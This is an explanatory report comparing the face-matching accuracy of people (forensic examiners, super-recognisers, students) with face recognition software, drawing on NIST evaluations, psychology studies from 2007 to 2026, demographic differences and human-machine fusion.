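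NIST therefore distinguishes between investigation, where the software lists the most similar faces whatever their scores, and identification, where a face must also score at or above a threshold. In identification, NIST counts a search as a miss if the right person is in the gallery but the software does not return them with a high enough score.

NIST also tests verification, the task in LFW, but at much lower false match rates. In August 2020, the most accurate programs missed between 0.25% and 0.35% of matched pairs in the visa and mugshot categories, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. For the visa photographs, the threshold allowed one false match in a million.

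By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 programs, and even those well below the top were accurate. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the program ranked 112th on border photographs missed 1.08% of matched pairs, again at one false match in a million. Megvii's 2015 system had missed 34% at a false match rate ten times higher. The two tests used different photographs, so the comparison is inexact, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

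LFW accuracy combines missed matches and false matches in one figure, so it can hide a large difference in false matches. A program with the 2026 error rates, missing 1.08% of matched pairs and making almost no false matches, would score 99.46% on a test with equal numbers of matched and mismatched pairs. FaceNet scored 99.63% on LFW, but it accepted 0.3% of the mismatched pairs, which is 3,000 times the rate NIST allowed. For a border agency, the program with the lower accuracy could easily be the better choice.

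The ranking of programs depends on the type of photograph. NIST's test categories include mugshots taken at least 12 years apart and visa photographs with the head turned at least 45 degrees. In March 2026, a program from the company ROC came fourth on ordinary mugshots but 14th on photographs with turned heads. A single accuracy figure, from LFW or any other test, can't show such differences.

The largest searches in 2026 used a gallery of 12 million people. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French company that sells face recognition to governments, announced in August that its program ranked first in these searches. It also reported more than 40% fewer errors than its 2025 submission when matching visa and border photographs. Accuracy has kept improving long after LFW scores stopped rising. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that the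 leading companies are also getting closer to one another in accuracy.

Accuracy still differs between demographic groups. In 2019, NIST tested nearly 200 programs on more than 18 million photographs, and the accuracy of most varied widely across groups, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* page. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page now gives separate figures for how missed matches and false matches vary by age, sex and race. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the differences persisted in the September 2026 verification results.

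## What do studies built to compare people and machines find?

NIST's tests compare programs only with each other. Psychologists and computer scientists, some of them at NIST, have also run experiments that give people and programs the same pairs of strangers' faces. Programs did better than people on some photographs as early as 2007. By 2018, the best of four networks scored slightly above the median forensic examiner on a very difficult test, though about a third of the examiners scored higher than the network.

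### Programs ahead in 2007

*Face Recognition Algorithms surpass humans matching faces across changes in illumination* (Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues, 2007) made its claim in the year LFW appeared, seven years before DeepFace. The study compared people with seven programs on pairs of photographs from the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, one taken under controlled lighting and the other under uncontrolled lighting. People rated how sure they were that the two photographs showed the same person, and the programs computed a similarity score. Kumar and colleagues later adapted this procedure for LFW.

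The researchers used a simple program, similar to eigenfaces, to sort the pairs into easy and difficult ones. A matched pair counted as difficult if the program rated the two photographs as unusually different, and a mismatched pair if it rated them as unusually alike. Three of the seven programs beat the people on the difficult pairs, and six beat them on the easy ones. The selection is unlikely to have favoured software, because the difficult pairs were those that a program was likely to get wrong.

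At the time, face recognition had a poor reputation, and changes in lighting still caused many errors. The programs outperformed people because people were not very good at the task either. But the photographs were mostly frontal and of good quality, so the result is weak evidence about performance on turned heads or blurred video.

### Where people still led in 2014

*Comparison of Human and Computer Performance Across Face Recognition Experiments* (Phillips and O'Toole, 2014) reviewed the comparisons that had accompanied face recognition competitions since 2005. Programs were consistently better on frontal faces in still images, while people were better on video and on difficult pairs of stills. The review appeared a few months before DeepFace, so it describes the last programs before deep networks became dominant.

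How researchers chose the difficult pairs affects what the human lead means. For one set, they picked pairs that the leading programs of 2006 got completely wrong, with every matched pair scoring lower than every mismatched pair. The programs' AUC on that set was therefore 0, while random guessing would average 0.5. People were almost certain to do better, just as they were when Megvii tested them only on its software's failures.

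People may also have used more than the face. In a 2013 experiment with photographs whose faces gave almost no useful information, Allyson Rice, Phillips, O'Toole and others showed some people the face alone and others the person with the face hidden. Accuracy was close to chance with the face alone, but as high with the face hidden as with the whole picture, so people must have used the body. The participants still believed they had relied mainly on facial features. In *The role of the face and body in person identification*, Phillips, Rice and O'Toole also measured the two kinds of information separately, using programs' similarity scores for more than a million pairs to vary how much useful information the faces contained.

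People identified the person in such pairs more often than the programs did. But the programs compared only faces, so this does not show that people were better at comparing faces. The LFW workers who did well with every face blacked out had a similar advantage.

### Five groups of people and four networks

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, tested five groups of people. Facial examiners make slow, rigorous comparisons that courts may use as evidence. Facial reviewers work faster and often produce leads for the police. The other groups were super-recognisers, fingerprint examiners (who have forensic training, but not in faces) and students, who stood in for the general population.

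Everyone rated the same 20 pairs, 12 showing the same person and 8 showing different people, on a scale from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The photographs showed volunteers at the University of Notre Dame, not celebrities. Phillips and colleagues checked that none of the four networks had trained on images from that collection.

| Group | People | Median AUC | Scored above the 95th percentile of students | Scored above the best network |
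|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% | 35% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% | 13% |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% | 23% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% | not reported |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | about 5% | not reported |

The networks dated from 2015 to 2017:

| Network | AUC | Position among students |
|---|---|---|
| A2015 | 0.68 | 53rd percentile |
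| A2016 | 0.76 | 76th percentile |
| A2017a | 0.85 | 91st percentile |
| A2017b | 0.96 | 98th percentile |

A2017b beat 73 of the 100 face specialists. A2015, the VGG-Face network of Parkhi and colleagues, had beaten the workers' score on LFW's tight crops, but on these pairs it did no better than the median student.

Individual scores varied widely around the medians. Each of the three specialist groups included at least one person who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included at least one person with a perfect score. Examiners are more accurate than students on average, but a court cannot assume that the particular examiner it hires will be more accurate than a student.

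With only 20 pairs, small differences in AUC mean little. There are 12 × 8 = 96 ways to compare a matched pair with a mismatched one. A2017b ordered about 92 of the 96 correctly, and the median examiner about 89. By a common approximation, the standard error of an AUC of 0.96 is about 0.045 with so few pairs, which is larger than the 0.03 gap between A2017b and the median examiner. The test shows a clear difference between A2017b and the students, but not between A2017b and the examiners.

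Examiners and reviewers had three months and could use their laboratory's tools, while students answered in a single session. The examiners' score is therefore a realistic measure of their professional work, but it is unclear how much of their lead over students came from skill rather than time and equipment.

Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, object to how the 2018 study defined super-recognisers. The study accepted anyone who had qualified on any one of several tests, including the Glasgow test, or who worked for a police force as a super-recogniser. Stricter criteria might have produced a higher median than 0.83. With only 13 people in the group, a few weak scores could also have lowered the median considerably.

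### Comparisons since 2020

In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) gave six commercial networks standard face-matching tests. The networks did better than typical people, and the best were almost perfect.

Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, used a harder test from 2018 that European forensic laboratories take to check their own work. It has 20 pairs, 13 matched and 7 mismatched, that resemble good-quality casework. They gave it to several groups of people and to ten openly available networks, including ArcFace:

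| Group | Number tested | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories, answering as teams | 19 | 0.974 |
| Forensic examiners | 16 | 0.910 |
| Super-recognisers | 37 | 0.880 |
| Networks | 10 | 0.876 |
| Novices | 106 | 0.762 |

The differences between examiners, super-recognisers and networks were not statistically significant, but all three groups clearly beat the novices. The laboratories, which had teams of two to seven people and access to their usual tools, beat all the other groups. Examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the test, compared with 1.1 hours for super-recognisers.

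Identical twins are a more extreme case. In *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, Parde, Strehle and colleagues (2023) showed 87 people pairs of photographs of the same person, of identical twins and of unrelated people. One photograph in each pair was frontal, and the other showed the head facing forwards or turned by 45 or 90 degrees. A face recognition network beat nearly everyone in all conditions. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (2026) points out that the participants were students and that trained examiners would almost certainly have done better. It also suggests comparing software with the best human performer instead of the average.

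Nobody gave people the "Goldilocks" twin test, so the networks' low scores on it don't show that people are better at telling twins apart.

*Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition*, published in 2025, describes networks as at least equal to the very best people, but Ramon and Vowels, writing in July 2026, consider it an open question how super-recognisers compare with face recognition technology. Their study examined 270 Berlin police officers, of whom 68 met laboratory criteria for super-recognisers. As a group, the 68 did better on tests made from real police material, but the laboratory criteria were less reliable at identifying the best individuals. The study did not test software on the same material.

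The openly available networks in Towler and colleagues' study are also weaker than the best commercial systems. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) write in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that modern systems can miss fewer than 1% of matched pairs at a false match rate below one in a million on images typical of government use. On ordinary passport-style photographs, such a system is very probably more accurate than any single person. It is less certain to beat the best examiners on pairs as hard as those used in 2018.

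### Who errs on which faces

People and networks can get equal scores while making quite different mistakes. Hancock and colleagues altered one photograph in some pairs so that the person appeared to be of another sex or race. People would reject such pairs, but the networks often classed them as matches, and the most accurate networks did so most often. On ordinary pairs, though, the same ones tended to be difficult for both people and networks.

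Towler and colleagues found less agreement. They correlated each person's ratings with each network's similarity scores. The average correlation was 0.27 for matched pairs but −0.19 for mismatched pairs, so the strangers who looked most alike to people tended to get lower similarity scores from the networks. They call this a profound difference in how people and networks judge similarity. But the test had only seven mismatched pairs, so chance alone could easily have produced the negative correlation. Combining a person with a network usually improved accuracy more than combining two people, which is better evidence of a difference.

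Examiners and super-recognisers also make different errors. Super-recognisers confidently judged two different people to be the same in 31.8% of their errors, while examiners made no such errors. Examiners answered "inconclusive" 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for super-recognisers, and mostly had low confidence when they were wrong. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, likewise found that examiners used the whole confidence scale, while super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident end.

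In the 2018 study, examiners were also rarely wrong when most confident. They gave the strongest "same person" rating to 0.9% of mismatched pairs and the strongest "different people" rating to 1.8% of matched pairs. Such errors matter most in court, where a confident but mistaken expert could help convict an innocent person.

An AUC does not capture this difference. Suppose someone rates all 12 matched pairs +3 and all 8 mismatched pairs +2. Every matched pair ranks above every mismatched one, so the AUC is a perfect 1.0. But both ratings mean "same person", so the rater is wrong about all eight mismatched pairs and only 60% of the answers are correct.

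### The other-race effect

People generally recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races, which psychologists call the other-race effect. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011) looked for a similar effect in software. They combined eight programs from Western countries into one "Western algorithm" and five from East Asian countries into an "East Asian algorithm".

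At the low false match rates that security systems need, the Western algorithm was more accurate on white faces and the East Asian algorithm on East Asian faces. The likely cause is the faces that developers used to build and test each algorithm, much as people's experience of faces depends on where they live.

The researchers then compared the algorithms with white and East Asian people on the same pairs, using a measure that covers all thresholds. People showed the usual other-race effect. On this measure, both algorithms did better on white faces, which made up most of the photograph collection, though the difference was much larger for the Western algorithm. The change of measure had reversed the East Asian algorithm's result. People's accuracy varied less with the race of the faces than the algorithms' did.

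These programs predate deep learning, so their effect sizes no longer apply. NIST's September 2026 results still show differences between groups, but NIST does not test people, so those results cannot show whether software or people treat different groups more equally. In 2024, Géraldine Jeckeln and others published cross-race tests designed for examiners, super-recognisers and software. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) review that work and other comparisons in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, and write that machines often score at or near the top of the human range.

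### Combining a person with a program

In the 2018 study, the most accurate answers came from averaging one examiner's ratings with A2017b's scores. The median AUC of these combinations was 1.0, higher than that of two examiners together. Adding the weaker A2016 or A2017a to an examiner helped about as much as adding a second examiner, and adding A2015 did not help. Without software, it took four examiners or three super-recognisers to reach a median of 1.0. Ten students together reached only 0.88, less than a typical examiner alone.

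To average the two, the researchers first have to put the program's scores on the human scale. Phillips and colleagues describe the conversion in their 2025 paper. If $s_i$ is the program's score for pair $i$, the rescaled score is

$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}\,(h_{\max} - h_{\min}) + h_{\min}$$

where $s$ and $h$ with subscripts give the lowest and highest scores from the program and from people. Suppose a program's similarities run from 0.1 to 0.9 and people's ratings from −3 to +3. A similarity of 0.7 becomes +1.5. If the person rates that pair −1, the average is +0.25, which leans slightly towards "same person".

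Averaging can also make things worse. The 2025 paper shows that it helps most when the two partners are about equally accurate, and a simple model explains why. Let $d_1$ be the gap between the better judge's average ratings of matched and mismatched pairs, measured in units of that judge's typical random error, and let $d_2$ be the same for the weaker judge. If the errors are equal in size and independent, averaging gives a gap of

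$$d = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This exceeds $d_1$ only if $d_2$ is more than about 41% ($\sqrt{2} - 1$) of $d_1$. If the errors follow a bell curve, a program with an AUC of 0.958 gains from a partner whose AUC is above about 0.76.

On the 20 pairs from 2018, A2017b had an exact AUC of 0.958, and the measured limit was 0.77, very close to the model's prediction. On an older test with 84 pairs, the 2025 study used VGG-Face, which scored 0.947. The model predicts a limit of about 0.75 for that test, but the measured limit was 0.855. People and VGG-Face may have made some of the same errors, and a correlation of about 0.4 between their errors would be enough to explain the difference.

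| Mean AUC | 84-pair test | 20-pair test |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Program averaged with every person | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Program averaged only with people above the limit | 0.969 | 0.975 |

On the 20-pair test, averaging the program with every participant gave a lower mean than using the program alone, because the weakest participants lowered the mean more than the others raised it. Choosing partners solved the problem, but Phillips and colleagues set the limit for inclusion using the same answers on which they measured the gain, which probably makes the gain look slightly too large. An employer would also have to test its staff first to know whom to include. These networks date from 2015 and 2017, and a partner can add little to a system that is already nearly perfect on its ordinary work.

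In practice, a person usually checks the software's decision instead of giving an independent rating. Phillips and colleagues cite experiments in which this checking lowered accuracy because people overruled correct decisions, even when they knew the software was generally better than they were.

Edakoth and colleagues tested whether reviewers could catch the false matches of four current commercial programs. They compared about 9 million pairs of passport-style photographs and picked pairs of different people that each program would accept as matches at different security settings. Each of 801 untrained people then judged nine of one program's false matches and three true matches, without seeing the program's decisions. People caught some of the errors, but fewer at stricter settings. A stricter setting removes the strangers who look only somewhat alike and leaves the closest lookalikes,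 whom people also find hard to tell apart.

Reviewers also did better with some programs' errors than with others', although the four programs were similarly accurate. That finding depends on only three mismatched pairs per program at each setting, so the order of the programs might have been different with other pairs. The experiment also doesn't show whether people or software are more accurate, because the software had got every mismatched pair wrong.

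### Design choices and reporting

The workers who judged LFW pairs in 2009 knew many of the faces, and Kumar and colleagues published only the workers' pooled scores. The 2018 study avoided both problems by using photographs of private individuals and reporting every participant's score. It also reported how many people took part and what training they had. The people and the networks judged the same 20 pairs, but the people may have been able to use parts of the images outside the face, which the networks ignored.

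The 2018 study also measured AUC instead of accuracy at one threshold. This makes people and software easier to compare, since one person's +1 may mean the same as another's +3, and a network's similarity scores use a different scale. But AUC gives equal weight to thresholds that nobody would use. A border agency cares about performance at very low false match rates, and eight mismatched pairs are too few to measure that.

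Published guidance on human baselines in AI evaluation asks for much of the same information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to report the number of human participants, statistics on their performance and the testing conditions. Developers should also report important differences between the human and AI tests, and explain why if they summarise the two sets of scores differently. By these criteria, the 2009 experiment falls short on the number of participants alone.

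Such gaps are still common. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that work with images and text. Only 49 included a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a numerical score. One stated a time limit for its human participants, and one gave the screen resolution. Both could change the result in face matching. Towler and colleagues found that super-recognisers did well when they saw a pair of faces for two seconds. Examiners were no better than students at that speed and did better than them only with 30 seconds.

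### Pairs chosen to be difficult

These studies mostly use pairs that researchers chose because they were difficult, so critics can object that the scores do not measure everyday ability. The choice of pairs certainly changes the scores. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) reports that untrained people averaged 89.9% on the Glasgow test but only 66% on the Kent Face Matching Test, which pairs a passport-style picture with a less formal one taken about nine months earlier or later.

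Difficult pairs are useful because a test cannot show who is better if almost everyone gets every pair right. They also resemble some police work. When police search a database with face recognition software, it returns the people who look most like the suspect, and an officer has to choose among them. *Selecting police super-recognisers* makes this argument for its own tests, in which software picked the lookalikes and many photographs of the same person were taken years apart.

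This is a good defence of using such tests to compare professionals. It works less well for comparing people with machines, because selection can change who comes first as well as how high the scores are. VGG-Face shows this clearly:

| Test | VGG-Face | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | 98.95% accuracy | above the pooled score of 97.53% |
| 84-pair test | AUC of 0.947 | above most of 73 people, 27 of them examiners |
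| 20-pair test of 2018 | AUC of 0.68 | level with the median student |

Part of the change between the last two tests comes from the time people had, which was 30 seconds per pair on the first and far longer on the second. But time limits do not affect the network, so they cannot explain why its score fell from 0.947 to 0.68.

For the 2018 test, Phillips and colleagues started with 9,307 photographs of 507 people and screened the pairs in several steps. They chose 12 of the final 20 pairs from those that had been hard for older programs and for students who did well at the task, and the other eight from those that the programs of 2006 had got completely wrong. They also used results from examiners who had seen the pairs for 30 seconds. The selection therefore made the test harder for both people and older software, though nobody can say exactly how much harder for each. They did not use the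 four networks in the study to select pairs, which may have given the networks some advantage over people.

The proportion of mismatched pairs also differs from that in everyday work. Eight of the 20 pairs in the 2018 study showed different people, while a passport officer may check thousands of genuine travellers before meeting one impostor. This proportion does not affect an AUC, but it might affect how closely an officer pays attention.
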